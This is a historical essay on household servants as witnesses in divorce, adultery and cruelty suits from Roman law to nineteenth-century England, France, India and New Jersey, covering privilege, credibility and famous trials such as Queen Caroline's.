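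Lawyers have privilege because the courts need them, not because their work is intimate. Freedman quotes Lord Brougham, the Lord Chancellor, who explained in 1833 that justice could not go on without people skilled in the law. A client who feared that his lawyer might become a witness would "only dare to tell his counsellor half his case". Secrecy therefore helps the court, since lawyers who know only half the facts argue cases badly. This reasoning did not extend to maids, because the courts could function without them, even though a maid who knew that her mistress had a lover might be far more deeply in her confidence than any solicitor.

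The judges kept the exception narrow. In *Barnes v. Harris*, an 1851 Massachusetts case, the court confined it to lawyers and the people whose help they needed to communicate with clients, such as interpreters and attorneys' clerks. The privilege covered what a clerk learned, even if he was as young and poorly paid as a footman, because he helped to prepare the client's case.

A more cynical explanation is that privileges go to groups with power. The Harvard commentary raises this possibility, and Maehle thinks the law on doctors reflected the balance of power between the legal and medical professions. In 1828 New York became the first American state to give doctors a privilege, and about twenty states and territories had followed by 1889. New York extended its privilege to nurses in 1904, so a nurse caring for a patient at home gained a protection that the housemaid never had.

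Employers would have been the main beneficiaries of a privilege that let servants refuse to testify, and employers filled both Houses of Parliament. A lack of political power therefore doesn't fully explain why the privilege didn't exist, even though servants had no professional body to lobby for them. Employers had a reason not to create it, because a husband who wanted to divorce his wife needed the servants' testimony.

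### Rome, France and India

Roman law handled the same problem far more brutally. It normally forbade torturing slaves for evidence against their owner, but made an exception for adultery. A wife who expected to be prosecuted could try to protect herself by freeing the slaves who knew about the affair, since the authorities could not so easily torture a free person. To prevent this, the law barred a wife from freeing or selling any of her slaves for sixty days after a divorce. Her former husband and her father had first claim to prosecute her during the same period. The ban appears in book 40 of the *Digest*, the collection of legal writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. The jurist Ulpian noted that it covered even slaves on a distant farm, who could not have seen anything. He called this extremely harsh, but said the law was written that way.

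Book 48 also describes how the state confiscated slaves after torturing them in an adultery case, so that they would not withhold the truth for fear of returning to the accused. Ulpian still did not think torture was reliable. He wrote that some people could endure anything and others would tell any lie to make it stop. But the Romans had recognized a problem that English law largely left alone, which was that a witness might depend for her home on the person she testified against. An English maid who gave evidence against her mistress might return to the same house that evening or find that she had lost her place there.

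Under Article 251 of the French Civil Code, neither side in a divorce case could have a witness excluded for being a relative or servant of the spouses, though a party could exclude the couple's children and other descendants (Criminocorpus, *Code civil*, 2023). The court was to give relatives' and servants' evidence whatever weight was reasonable. In ordinary civil suits, by contrast, the French procedure code of 1806 let a party object to servants as witnesses. The drafters of Article 251 evidently accepted that divorce courts needed servants' testimony.

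France abolished divorce in 1816 and restored it in 1884. A procedural law of 1886, also reproduced by Criminocorpus, again allowed courts to hear the spouses' servants and excluded descendants, though it dropped the reminder about weighing the evidence. Servants thus lacked the protection that spared children from having to choose between their parents. By contrast, under France's penal code of 1810, as Maehle notes, doctors, midwives and others who revealed professional secrets faced up to six months in prison, unless the law required them to speak.

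An officer stationed in British India who wanted a full divorce needed a private Act of Parliament, but his servants could not usually travel to London to testify. Varma's *Servant Testimonies and Anglo-Indian Homes in Nineteenth-Century India* describes how, from 1820, the Supreme Courts of Calcutta, Madras and Bombay could summon witnesses, take their evidence on Parliament's behalf and send the record to London. Varma has collected about thirty such trials from the following forty years, including some from Ceylon.

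The change gave husbands in India a remedy that already existed in England. It did much less for their wives, who rarely appeared in these courts or brought witnesses of their own. The peers in London now decided cases from the written testimony of servants they had never seen, much as church-court judges did. The power to summon servants also had limits when they moved between distant jobs. In the Cunliffe case of 1823, a search for a former nursemaid failed.

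### Was it right to make them speak?

The main argument for compelling servants to testify is the lack of other evidence. A Roman imperial law of 449 allowed the torture of slaves in some divorce disputes, for the stated reason that outsiders cannot easily testify to what happens inside a home. In England, a beaten wife might likewise have had only the servants to confirm her story.

Freedman uses a 1932 Minnesota case to show how a privilege can keep relevant evidence out of court. A Mrs Palmer claimed on her husband's accident policy, which did not cover carbon monoxide poisoning. She had found him on the garage floor with the car's engine running. Two doctors had noticed the cherry-red face typical of the gas, but the state's medical privilege excluded their evidence, and the insurer had to pay. A privilege for servants might have excluded every witness in an adultery suit.

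Compelling servants to testify also made the system somewhat fairer. If they had been free to choose, most who came forward would probably have been those whose employer encouraged them. A subpoena let a wife call her husband's footman, if she could pay for it.

Courts relied on servants' testimony partly because they did not let spouses testify about adultery until 1869. Servants became less necessary after that, but courts still needed another witness when the spouses contradicted each other.

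The main argument against forcing servants to testify is that it makes every servant a potential informer and so puts every home under surveillance. The American law professor Thomas Krattenmaker, quoted in the Harvard commentary, argued in 1973 that privacy means control over who learns what about us. A court takes away this control when it forces a confidant to speak. He proposed a qualified privilege for confidences between people "in a position of close personal trust", which might have covered a lady's maid who had served for twenty years.

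It is hard to say how much the fear of testimony changed life at home. In 1974 the US Supreme Court doubted that President Nixon's advisers would speak less frankly because a court might, on rare occasions, ask for their conversations. Most English families could have reasoned the same way, since few were ever involved in a divorce case. Employers did send servants out of the room, but they also worried about gossip and blackmail. "Surveillance" is a fair word for marriages that were already failing, where the threat was much more real because either spouse might be collecting witnesses.

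Katz (1974), in *Privileged Communications*, raises two other objections to compelled testimony. A witness torn between loyalty and an oath may lie, and if the court believes her, forcing her to testify has made the verdict worse. It is also cruel to force someone to betray a person who trusted her. Katz proposed that accused people should be able to keep out of evidence anything they had told someone in justified confidence, whatever their relationship. Under this rule the Duchess of Kingston could probably have stopped Hawkins from repeating what she had told him, though Cradock could still have described the wedding. But Katz wanted the rule only for criminal trials and would have abolished such privileges in civil ones, reasoning that a civil court settles rights between two people. Divorce and criminal conversation were civil matters, so even this broad proposal would still have required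 servants to testify.

On balance the courts were right to compel servants, given that they would not hear the spouses, but the amount they made servants tell is much harder to defend. Hervey offered a remedy in 1768, when he was planning a divorce and had bundles of evidence against his wife. He sent Hawkins to suggest to her that her lawyers and his read through the depositions together and strike out anything indecent or scandalous that his case did not need. She chose the jactitation suit instead.

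## What did servants tell the courts, and were they believed?

Few of the servants who testified about adultery had seen it happen. Most had seen a visit, heard a noise or found a bed in an unexpected state. The court had to decide what this evidence meant and whether the servant was honest, which the other side often denied.

### Two pillows

In December 1738 the actor Theophilus Cibber sued William Sloper, a rich young man, for criminal conversation with his wife, the actress Susannah Cibber, and claimed £5,000. His best eyewitness was a landlord named Hayes. According to *Three Remarkable and Scarce Trials*, a collection printed in 1764, Hayes had let rooms in London to Anne Hopson, the Cibbers' former maid, and noticed that Sloper and Mrs Cibber kept meeting there. He bored holes in a partition, watched them from a closet and described what he saw until the judge said the court needed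 no more detail. Sloper's lawyers partly admitted the affair but argued that Cibber had agreed to it, and they called the servants to prove this.

Hopson told the court that she had gone back to work for the Cibbers that spring. Cibber took her aside, made her promise secrecy and told her about the affair. He was leaving for France, and he wanted Hopson to stay with his wife so that the other servants would not find out. In the summer the Cibbers and Sloper shared a house at Burnham in Buckinghamshire, where they chose bedrooms with a connecting door. At night Mrs Cibber undressed in her husband's room, took a pillow from his bed and went into Sloper's room. Cibber shut the door after her and said, "Good night my dear". Some mornings he knocked to call them to breakfast.

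Hopson was an easy witness to attack because she had helped the lovers meet and had left with them after the final quarrel, and Cibber still owed her money. But Jane Philips, who made the beds at Burnham, supported her story. She said she found two pillows but the mark of only one sleeper in Cibber's bed, and one pillow but the marks of two sleepers in Sloper's. Philips had never seen Mrs Cibber undress and did not know who brought the pillow back each morning, so she made few claims that the other side could dispute.

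A witness for Cibber also supported Hopson's account. Carter, the landlord of the family's lodgings in Kensington, said that after supper Cibber used to walk to another lodging a mile and a half away, with a man carrying a lantern, and Sloper stayed the night. Sloper also paid for the housekeeping. The jury evidently believed both sides' witnesses, because it found for Cibber but awarded him only £10.

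### Servants as detectives

*Three Remarkable and Scarce Trials* reports that Lord Abergavenny won £10,000 from his friend Richard Lyddel in 1730, mostly on the testimony of his own servants. At least seven of Abergavenny's nine witnesses worked in his house. A maid, Elizabeth Hopping, had looked through a keyhole at nine in the morning and seen Lady Abergavenny and Lyddel against the parlour door. A laundry maid at a window opposite had seen them kiss and, about a quarter of an hour later, noticed that the shutters were partly closed. The porter had seen nothing improper, but he reported that, by his orders, Lady Abergavenny was at home to nobody else when Lyddel visited.

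Matthews, his lordship's personal attendant, found Lady Abergavenny's door fastened one evening. When she opened it, she complained that he had flung it so hard that he would make the bolt fly. He later flung the door several times to test this, and the bolt never moved. That autumn, while copying leases in the room below Lyddel's, he heard a man's voice and the creak of a bed. After hearing the same sounds on other mornings, he brought in Osman, the steward, to listen with him. Finally, with their master's approval, the two men and a relation of his hid in a closet next to Lyddel's bedroom and caught the couple together.

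Matthews seems to have understood what a court would want. He tested one explanation by experiment and found a second witness to the noises, Osman. But the two had the same employer, so their agreement was weaker evidence than that of two strangers. Lyddel's lawyers did not contest the adultery, but argued that the household could have prevented it as easily as discovered it, and had set a trap instead.

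The case also shows how long servants could keep a secret from their master. Hopping looked through the keyhole in December 1728. She told another servant, who told Osman, but nobody told Lord Abergavenny until the following November. When counsel asked Hopping why she had not told her master, she answered that he would not have believed her and that she did not dare raise it unless he asked.

### The nursemaid who fell asleep

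Ramonee, the nursemaid in the Cunliffe case from British India, had not set out to watch anyone. Varma reconstructs what she saw. She was about thirty and came from Patna. In 1817 she looked after the baby of a couple called Loftus, who were staying with Major Cunliffe and his wife Louisa in Cawnpore. Ramonee slept with the child in Mrs Loftus's bedroom, and Mr Loftus slept in the next room.

Ramonee twice saw Louisa Cunliffe go into Mr Loftus's room late at night. He lifted the mosquito net around his bed and invited Louisa to sit down. They talked, but Ramonee could not understand the language. She fell asleep both times, so she could not say when Louisa left.

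Ramonee had therefore seen two visits and heard talk she could not understand, and she knew nothing about the rest of either night. Her evidence was still crucial to proving the affair before the Calcutta court in 1818. The court had to infer adultery from the hour, the bed and the lack of any obvious innocent reason for the visits. An English-speaking maid might have helped or hurt Louisa's case by reporting whether the two talked about love or about the children Louisa had just sent to school in England.

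When Cunliffe applied for a full divorce in 1823, the court looked for Ramonee again. Its messenger learned only that she had fallen ill in Patna during a cholera epidemic and moved away. Three of Cunliffe's male servants testified. They had served eight to twelve years, much longer than Ramonee, but only Cocundoo, the torchbearer, knew anything intimate. On the river journey to Cawnpore, he had lit Louisa's way back to her boat after she dined on the Loftuses' boat. A servant's knowledge depended much more on where his work took him than on how long he had been in the house.

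Varma notes that the British in India generally regarded Indians as untrustworthy witnesses. These divorce cases weakened that view a little, because a British husband had to ask the court to believe Indian witnesses in order to win.

### What the footman felt in the boat

Vice-Admiral Henry Codrington's divorce suit reached the new Divorce Court in July 1864. He accused his wife Helen of adultery during his posting in Malta, and his lawyers called several of the household's servants. *The Codrington Divorce*, by Friends of Lydiard Park, quotes *The Times* on the evidence of George Duff, a footman until 1861. Duff testified that Mrs Codrington and a Lieutenant Mildmay often came home late from the opera in the admiral's gondola, a trip of about twenty minutes, and that they sat in an unlit cabin while he stood outside with his back to the door.

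| What Duff reported | How he knew | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mildmay had his arm round her neck in a passage after midnight | He saw it, and turned back | Whether they did anything more |
| They sat together in a dark room for up to an hour | He knew that they were in there | What they did |
| There was whispering and a rustling of dresses | He heard it | What caused the rustling |
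| The gondola hung to one side and the cabin door shook | He saw the movement, and moved across to balance the boat | Whether they were only sitting side by side |
| Pieces of her head-dress and bodice lay where he had heard noises the night before | He found them the next morning | How they had come off |

The embrace is the strongest evidence because it needs the least interpretation. People remember the boat, but two people on the same bench would also have made it lean.

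The cook, Sarah Nichols, testified that on a family trip to the mountains she had carried letters from Mrs Codrington's bedroom to Mildmay's four or five times, and had then refused to take any more. She did not say what was in them. Her refusal suggests that she suspected an affair, but her suspicion did not prove there was one.

Codrington got his divorce, but not on the servants' evidence alone. A friend in whom both spouses had confided also testified, and the Friends of Lydiard Park consider her evidence more damaging. The *Sydney Morning Herald* thought the evidence as a whole gave a definite picture of a guilty woman, but that "taken separately, the proofs are legally weak". Weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they come from different people who might each have been wrong in a different way, but they add much less when most come from one footman, who may have made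 up his mind after the first incident and interpreted the rest to fit.

In the Campbell case of 1886, the jury tried to check a servant's evidence for itself. Lord Colin Campbell and his wife each accused the other of adultery. A butler swore that he had looked through a keyhole and seen Lady Colin with Captain Shaw, the head of London's fire brigade. Her side disputed that he could have seen this, and jurors went to the house to look through the keyhole. They could learn from the visit how much of the room was visible, but not whether the butler had ever looked. They decided that neither spouse had committed adultery.

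### What is your word worth?

From the mid-sixteenth century to the late seventeenth, church courts ranked witnesses by routinely asking what they were worth, meaning the value of their movable goods after debts, on the theory that people with property were harder to bribe. It was a common jibe that a poor witness would swear to anything for a drink.

Roughly one in fifteen witnesses described themselves as servants, judging by the surviving answers of more than 13,500 witnesses from London, York, several other dioceses and Cambridge University's courts. About a quarter of the witnesses were women, and 12 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men said they were servants. These figures cover every kind of dispute, including wills and tithes. Servants were probably more common in suits about marriage, where women made up nearly a third of the witnesses. Of all the single women who testified,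 70 per cent were in service.

| Answer to the question of worth | Men | Single women |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a positive sum of money | 74 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Said that they were poor, or worth little or nothing | 10 per cent | More than half |

A maid was therefore likely to fail the test before she said anything about the case. Some poor witnesses tried to answer the objection in advance. In 1594 a Cambridge wife told the court that she was worth little or nothing once her debts were paid, but that she earned her living honestly.

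Poor women also faced more attacks on their character. Other witnesses discussed the reputations of 617 people in the sample. Women made up 34 per cent of these, well above their share of all witnesses, and more than half of the women were poor, compared with 29 per cent of the men. One woman said that Grace King, a labourer's wife, was a foolish creature who did not know what an oath was and had had three bastards. But about half of the women whose credit came into question received a favourable or mixed report from their fellow witnesses, almost the same proportion as for men.

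Wealth was a poor guide to honesty in adultery cases. Rich witnesses could resist a small bribe, but they had not seen what servants saw while making the beds. Judging witnesses by wealth also ignored the pressures particular to servants. A maid who still worked for the husband depended on him for her wages and home, one whom the wife had dismissed might want revenge, and one who had left on good terms might need a reference from either spouse. A lawyer could use any of these positions to challenge a servant's testimony, so hardly any servant was free of suspicion.

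Courts tried to deal with the problem by asking for corroboration. The church courts usually wanted at least two witnesses, but the fifteenth-century judge Sir John Fortescue thought this a weak safeguard because any man who tried could find two people ready to lie out of fear, love or hope of gain. An employer with ten servants could easily have found two among them. Corroboration was more convincing when it came from someone with a different employer, like Cibber's landlord in Kensington, or from a detail that the witness did not claim to understand, like the marks in the beds at Burnham.

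### "Non mi ricordo"

The most famous attack on a servant's evidence took place in the House of Lords in 1820. George IV had just become king and wanted to be rid of his wife, Caroline, who had lived abroad for six years. The Royal Collection Trust's *Minutes of evidence taken on the second reading of the Bill* explains that a normal divorce suit might have exposed his own affairs. His government instead introduced a bill to dissolve the marriage and take away her title, alleging adultery with Bartolomeo Pergami, an Italian she had first employed as a courier. The Lords heard witnesses on the bill much as a court would.

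The first was Teodoro Majocchi, an Italian manservant who had worked for Caroline for nearly three years. Much of his evidence was about bedrooms. In Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he says that on a journey through Germany Caroline and Pergami usually had connecting rooms, away from everyone else's. He also described a night in Genoa when thieves got into the house. He fired at them, ran to Pergami's door and knocked louder and louder, but nobody answered. Pergami appeared about a quarter of an hour later, and the peers were supposed to conclude that he had been in someone else's bed.

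Henry Brougham, who led Caroline's defence, then asked Majocchi where everybody else had slept. Majocchi did not remember where Caroline's physician or William Austin, a young member of her household, had their rooms in Naples. He did not know where the maids slept, and could not say whether the ship on which they had sailed round the Mediterranean had two sailors or twenty-two. He answered "Non mi ricordo" ("I do not remember") more than 200 times, and the phrase became a national joke. The satirist William Hone used it as the title of a pamphlet, with a woodcut by George Cruikshank.

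Brougham's method was clever because he did not have to prove any particular answer false. A servant who had simply lived in the house should have remembered some details and forgotten others on every subject. Majocchi remembered the two bedrooms that mattered to the king's lawyers and very little else, as one would expect of a coached witness.

Majocchi's answers also have a more innocent explanation. The questions covered events up to five years old, and a footman who slept in the ship's hold would not necessarily know where the officers slept. He was also testifying through an interpreter, who told the peers that Majocchi was "frightened out of his wits" and did not understand the most common words. When the interpreter asked him to explain his repeated answer, Majocchi said he meant that he did not recollect having seen the thing. Some of the 200 answers may therefore have been his cautious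 way of saying that he had not seen it.

A less famous exchange did Majocchi's evidence more harm. He had slept in a small room next to Pergami's while Pergami was ill in Naples. He first said that he had seen no way from the princess's room to Pergami's except through that small room. A few questions later he agreed that there was another. If so, the princess would not have needed to walk past Majocchi's bed to visit Pergami in secret.

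### The rules that came out of the queen's case

Caroline's lawyers also wanted to use earlier statements by the king's witnesses. Louise Demont, a former maid of the queen's, testified against her but had earlier written letters praising her. One letter implied that somebody had offered Demont a bribe. The defence tried to question Demont about the letters' contents without first showing them to her.

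The peers asked the judges whether an ordinary court would allow this. The judges answered that it would not, as recorded in the House of Lords' *Opinions given by the Judges* (1820). Counsel first had to show the witness the letter, or at least a few lines of it, and ask whether she had written it. If she admitted it, the letter itself was the evidence, and the court should have all of it, because a lawyer who paraphrased one damaging sentence might leave out another that explained it.

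A similar question came up in October about spoken words. William Carrington, an English valet, was ready to swear that Majocchi had talked to him at length about a Baron Ompteda, who the defence claimed had spied on Caroline and had false keys made to her rooms. Majocchi had told the Lords that he could not remember the baron's name or any trouble over keys. Carrington's testimony would therefore make Majocchi look like a liar, but nobody had asked Majocchi about the conversation.

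The judges again said no. According to Hansard, Chief Justice Abbott reasoned that an honest person can forget a subject completely until a slight hint brings it back. Proof that a man had once talked about something did not show that he had it in mind when he testified, and it was unfair to contradict him without first reminding him of the conversation. Lord Erskine, a former Lord Chancellor, objected that this technicality could keep the truth out of court. Brougham added that the defence had come to the hearing without knowing who the witnesses would be, and so could not have prepared every question. Abbott answered that in a serious case the court should call the witness back and ask him.

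The Lords did so that day. Majocchi denied the whole conversation and said "these things are quite new to me". Carrington then swore that Majocchi had told him about the false keys and said he would have killed the baron like a dog if the princess had allowed it.

The peers tested Carrington too, asking the colour of the villa where he and Majocchi had talked, whether its garden had a wall and why he had left the navy. He was not sure whether the conversation took place in 1817 or 1818. He could name only one of the eight or ten servants who had heard Majocchi discuss the same subject at dinner. He also admitted that he had read Majocchi's evidence before he went to the queen's solicitor. Hostile cartoonists could have mocked him for that too, but he was an Englishman on the popular side.

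Lawyers attacked Demont's sexual conduct, which they seldom did with footmen. She had sworn that she slept alone every night in Naples. Another English valet, John Whitcombe, testified that he had often been alone with her in her bedroom with the door locked and bolted. The Lord Chancellor explained that a lawyer could ask a witness about her own immorality and that she could refuse to answer, although people would then suspect the worst. If she denied it, the other side could not call anyone to contradict her. The rule protected her from a separate dispute over her conduct, but the peers had already heard Whitcombe's testimony.

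Both of the judges' rulings gave servants some protection against surprise questions, but they also let a dishonest witness see what was coming and gave her a moment to think. England abolished the requirement to show the letter first in 1854, and the American federal courts did the same in 1975. As late as 2014, fourteen American states still had some version of it.

The Lords passed the bill, but the government withdrew it because the Commons would clearly have rejected it. It is uncertain how many of the witnesses lied. The Royal Collection Trust reports that many had taken bribes, and that some people suggested George had ordered this. Duke University Libraries' *Non Mi Ricordo*, a note on Cruikshank's woodcut, blames the king outright. A paid witness can still tell the truth, and many people at the time suspected Majocchi of perjury but accepted that his story had some basis in fact.

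### One servant's word

By the end of the nineteenth century, an accused wife could often deny the charge on oath, which changed the position of a servant who was the only witness against her. In *Brown v Brown*, a Jersey City husband petitioned for divorce in November 1898, accusing his wife of adultery with a younger man, Will Cane. He won at first. When New Jersey's highest court reviewed the case in 1901, Judge Vredenburgh found that the evidence supported only two specific charges. One rested entirely on the testimony of a servant, Maria Mitchell, and the other entirely on that of a private detective.

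Under New Jersey law, a single witness could be enough, even against the wife's denial, depending on the probability of the story, the character of the witness and the consistency of the evidence. Mitchell claimed that she came up from the kitchen one evening with a message about breakfast and saw Mrs Brown and Cane in a compromising position on a lounge. Vredenburgh rejected her account on all three tests.

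He thought it improbable because the lamps were lit and the doors stood open. Cane's sister and a lawyer were in the adjoining rooms, the children were upstairs, and servants might pass at any moment. Mitchell's account was also inconsistent. She first said that she had opened the door unexpectedly and later that it was already partly open, and she could not say whether it had been September or October. Her character counted against her because she could not write her name and would not say her age, where she came from or whether she was married. Four people, including Mrs Brown and Cane, contradicted her on oath.

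The change in her story about the door mattered because it affected what she could have seen. Her illiteracy did not affect what she could see, and Vredenburgh was too quick to treat a lack of education as a lack of morals. The argument from probability assumes that lovers are careful. By that standard, Hopping's story about Lady Abergavenny at the parlour door was also unbelievable, yet Lyddel's own lawyers admitted the adultery.

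The case against Mitchell was much stronger when Vredenburgh turned to how the husband had collected his witnesses. In late August 1898 Brown met another of the household's servants, Lizzie McCabe, in New York. She told friends that he said he was going to get a divorce, took her to the theatre and a wine dinner, and kissed her. She stayed the night at his apartment. Mrs Brown dismissed her a few days later, and McCabe said she would "get even". Her testimony was extremely hostile. Vredenburgh wrote that such treatment would lead a servant to tell what she did not know.

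Brown then hired the detective. Between 9 September and 1 November four new servants joined the household, Mitchell among them, and Vredenburgh thought the husband or the detective had arranged it. All four became important witnesses against the wife. They testified as if it were suspicious that she took a cup of hot water upstairs at bedtime. Brown had also suggested that she go to the theatre with Cane, and the detective followed them there.

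The detective's own evidence was even weaker. He had stood on a rocking chair outside a friend's house on a stormy night, looking at shadows on a window blind. He had never spoken to Mrs Brown, but he identified her by her voice from the words "You naughty fellow". Vredenburgh pointed out that anyone can cast a convincing shadow of an animal on a blind with two hands and a lamp.

Vredenburgh thought Mitchell's story was partly true. In his experience, even corrupt witnesses usually started from something true and distorted it. He accepted that Mrs Brown and Cane had probably been in the back room together that evening, but believed Mitchell's account of what they were doing there was false. All fifteen judges voted to reverse the divorce, although the lower court judge had gone through the same testimony at length and believed it.

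## Whom did servants' testimony protect and whom did it harm?

The servants who spied on Lady Abergavenny helped her husband win £10,000, while other servants helped wives get away from husbands who beat them. Wives suing for cruelty needed witnesses as much as husbands suing for adultery did, and most of the violence happened at home, where servants could see or hear it.

### The maids who stepped in

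*Allies, Accomplices, Avengers* (Couling, 2022) found that maidservants were the most important group of witnesses in seventeenth-century separation suits in the Court of Arches, the Archbishop of Canterbury's appeal court. Some had been hit or had intervened themselves. In 1673 Ann Copley testified that John Hooper threw an iron candlestick at his wife, who dodged it, and that it hit Copley on the arm. Jane Harrison threw wig powder in her master's face, and she and a chambermaid once pulled at him to keep him from hurting his wife.

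Not every servant dared to intervene. Martha Cooper told the court in 1664 that her mistress had called her by name one night and asked whether Cooper would let her be murdered. Cooper did not go in because she was afraid that her master would kill her too. There is good reason to believe this admission, since it helped neither side's case and made Cooper look bad.

Maids who did the washing could also say who had brought venereal disease into a marriage. Isabelle Bernard found suspicious spots on her master's shirts but none on her mistress's shifts.

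Some husbands changed their behaviour because of witnesses, though not always for the better. John Cremor reportedly told his wife that an earlier suit had taught him not to strike her publicly, but that he knew other ways to harm her. Isaac Garrard had to promise the watch that he would not strike his wife, but then tore her clothes and chased her about the house, reminding her that this was not striking. Fear of testimony may have spared these women some blows, but it also led their husbands to forms of cruelty that were harder to prove.

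### Captain Prescott and Mrs Evans

Isaac Prescott, a naval captain, first hit his wife Jane six days after their wedding in January 1779. More Than Nelson's *The trial of Captain Isaac Prescott for cruelty to his wife* (2018) describes nearly four years of beatings. The couple's landlady and Prescott's servants testified that he flew into rages and swore at Jane for no apparent cause. When he refused her breakfast, a servant, John Silk, tried to sneak her some, and Prescott assaulted him. In October 1782, when Jane was pregnant, a maid ran in to stop a beating, but Prescott locked the maid out and kept beating Jane. Jane fled to her father nine days later.

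People outside the household had seen the violence too. A friend the couple visited at Lymington heard screams, ran upstairs and found Prescott standing over his wife with a stick. Prescott's illegitimate daughter Georgiana, aged eleven, saw a great deal but was too young to testify.

In 1785 the London Consistory Court granted Jane a separation and £90 a year for life. Her father had given Prescott 2,000 guineas when the couple married, a sum the allowance would take more than 23 years to match. The navy never employed Prescott again, but he rose by seniority to full admiral and lived to ninety-three.

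Five years later Sir William Scott, a judge of the same court, explained in *Evans v Evans* (1790) how much a wife had to prove. He declined to define cruelty, but said he knew of no separation granted without proof of "a reasonable apprehension of bodily hurt". Bad temper and rude language did not count unless they threatened such harm. Refusing a wife the use of a carriage or a servant did not count either. He said the couple "must suffer in silence" if resistance and conciliation both failed.

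Much of what servants knew was therefore useless in court. A maid who had heard her master insult his wife every day for ten years was a less useful witness than one who had once seen him raise a stick. Augusta Evans's complaints were serious enough to pass the test, since Scott said they concerned her health and even her life. She lost because he decided that her witnesses had not proved them.

### Sex against a wife's will

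The common law did not recognise rape within marriage, and church law did not list it as a ground for separation, so a wife's lawyers had to present it as a form of cruelty. *Marriage is No Protection for Crime* (Cody, 2022) examines five eighteenth-century church-court suits in which sex was the central complaint. Servants had a part in four of them.

Lady Ashe refused to sleep with her husband, Sir James, after he gave her syphilis and three of their babies showed signs of it. One baby infected two wet nurses. One of them, Eleanor Forman, said that Sir James could not make it up to her even if he gave her his whole estate. He had also reportedly boasted to servants about a "pretty whore". But Lady Ashe's witnesses testified, apparently truthfully, that when she left the house in 1707 she said she was not ruling out sleeping with him again. The judge of the Court of Arches took this to mean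 that she could safely return, and ruled against her. She won on a further appeal, but Sir James kept the three surviving children and she was officially forbidden to see them.

Lady Warren's servants heard her scream at breakfast one day in March 1771, when her husband, Sir George, shook her, scratched her until she bled and pushed her under a sideboard. They told her afterwards that they had not dared to help "for fear of losing their Places". From then on she kept a servant beside her day and night. Two months later Sir George caught her alone. His footman and his bailiff, a noted boxer, picked her up by the head and feet, apparently to put her in a hired coach and send her away. She clung to a dining chair, and Sir George had the men cut it apart. He gave up at dawn, after her cries had roused the neighbours.

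Neither side's lawyers could say for certain what had happened under the sideboard. Sir George's lawyers called it a "love fit", while his wife's compared her to women whose husbands had sexually assaulted them. According to her counsel, nineteen witnesses swore that she could not live with Sir George in comfort, but only five swore that she could not live with him safely. The judge, John Bettesworth, rejected her suit. He attributed the wounds on her thighs to broken splints in her stays, although witnesses had specifically ruled this out.

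Hester Bowes, a maid in Canterbury, had more success. Her mistress, Philadelphia Balderston, was suing her husband William for adultery when he arrived in October 1765 with two pistols. He held Bowes so that she could not warn her mistress. The next day Bowes escaped and reported him to a justice of the peace, and he spent several days in jail. William later claimed that he and his wife had spent a friendly night together. If they had willingly resumed sex, he could argue that she had forgiven the adultery. Philadelphia's advocate replied that sharing a bed did not prove consent and that "a Man may commit a Rape on his own Wife". Bettesworth disbelieved William and granted the separation. The decisive evidence was that William had attended the baptisms of his illegitimate children.

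In the Popkin case of 1794, witnesses described a husband who had assaulted servants and other working women, caught a venereal disease and tried to drag his wife to bed. She had knelt in front of guests and servants and begged him to stop. Scott upheld her separation. He ruled that she did not have to wait until her husband succeeded, and that her forced promise to return to his bed did not count as forgiveness. He also called a husband's attempts to "debauch" his maids a strong act of cruelty to his wife. The maids' evidence about what he had done to them helped their mistress leave, but the suit offered them no remedy.

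### When the household worked for the husband

A husband who controlled the household could control which servants were left to testify. Elizabeth Beales, who waited on Ursula Cremor, told the Court of Arches in 1667 that John Cremor dismissed any servant who showed loyalty to his wife. According to Couling, Cremor put his niece in charge of the house and encouraged a dairymaid to defy Ursula, whom the maid nipped and pinched. Varma finds a similar imbalance in the Indian trials, where husbands paid the household and called its members as witnesses.

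In the Hubbard case of 1668, Grace Hubbard's former maid Mary Abbis swore that she had helped Grace meet a lover at the inn where Abbis then worked. Abbis's employers at the inn remembered a visitor who was probably Grace, but said the room had no bed. By then Abbis had gone back to work for John Hubbard.

A servant who testified to adultery could do much more damage to a wife than to a husband. Capern connects this double standard to property, because a wife's adultery could make another man's child heir to the estate. A dialogue by the Italian reformer Bernardino Ochino, sold in several English editions in the mid-seventeenth century, argued that only husbands were entitled to divorce a spouse for adultery. In practice, a husband could hope for damages and a new marriage, while a wife usually got a small allowance and lost her children.

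Even evidence of a husband's disease could be used against his wife. Grace Hubbard's servants could testify that both spouses had the pox, but her husband's side accused her of an affair with the physician who treated them.

### Trials for sale

Publishers made money from what servants said. A collection that included *The Trial Between Theophilus Cibber, Gent. Plaintiff, and William Sloper, Esq; Defendant* opened with an advertisement assuring buyers that nothing in it could offend the most modest reader, because the judges had kept indecent answers out of court. The advertisement also mentioned how much attention the trials had attracted. Cody cites another collection, *Trials for Adultery*, published in seven volumes between 1779 and 1781. A Mr Gurney took down Scott's judgment on the Evans marriage in shorthand, and it was published the same year, in 98 pages, as *In the Consistory Court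 of London*.

Testimony could harm even a wife who won her case, as it did Jane Prescott. Her husband had pulled her dress up over her face aboard his ship and ordered his coxswain to come in and look. To get free of him, she had to let witnesses describe the humiliation. A report of the trial went on sale in 1785, with a frontispiece that apparently showed him exposing her.

Lady Warren lost her case and was also publicly ridiculed. In 1794, more than twenty years after the breakfast, the satirist Charles Pigott wrote that Sir George had only been proving his manhood and that she had then accused him under oath of rape. She had never used the word "rape" in her court papers. When she died of burns in 1804, newspapers revived the story and reported that the couple had reconciled and lived together until his death, although he had in fact cut her out of his will.

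The publicity also reached people who were not parties to the suit. In 1786, Captain John Inglefield accused his wife Ann of adultery with John Webb, a Black servant he had brought back from overseas. More Than Nelson's *Captain Inglefield Sues his Wife for Adultery with a Black Servant* reports that Webb had become Ann's favourite at the expense of the other staff, which gave them a reason to think the worst of him. The lawyers' arguments appeared in print that year. A church-court suit was between husband and wife, so Webb could not defend himself as a party.

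Hannah Hardcastle, a maid in the Bound case of 1693, was in a similar position. The suit papers alleged that she and her mistress dressed as men and went out drinking until late at night. Witnesses called her lewd and scandalous, but she apparently never testified.

### Whose servant was she?

By law, the husband was the head of the household, and most of his wife's property became his on marriage, so he controlled the money for servants' wages. But in daily life the wife usually managed the maids. She worked alongside them and, when she was afraid of her husband, might sleep in their bed.

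Daily closeness often influenced servants' testimony more than wages did. In the Bolton case of 1668, three former maids testified for Hester Bolton, and a male apothecary testified for her husband. One of the maids, Mary Sherwin, had worked for Hester for twelve or thirteen years, through two marriages, and had lent her money. The loan shows loyalty, but it may also have given Sherwin a reason to want her mistress to win an allowance.

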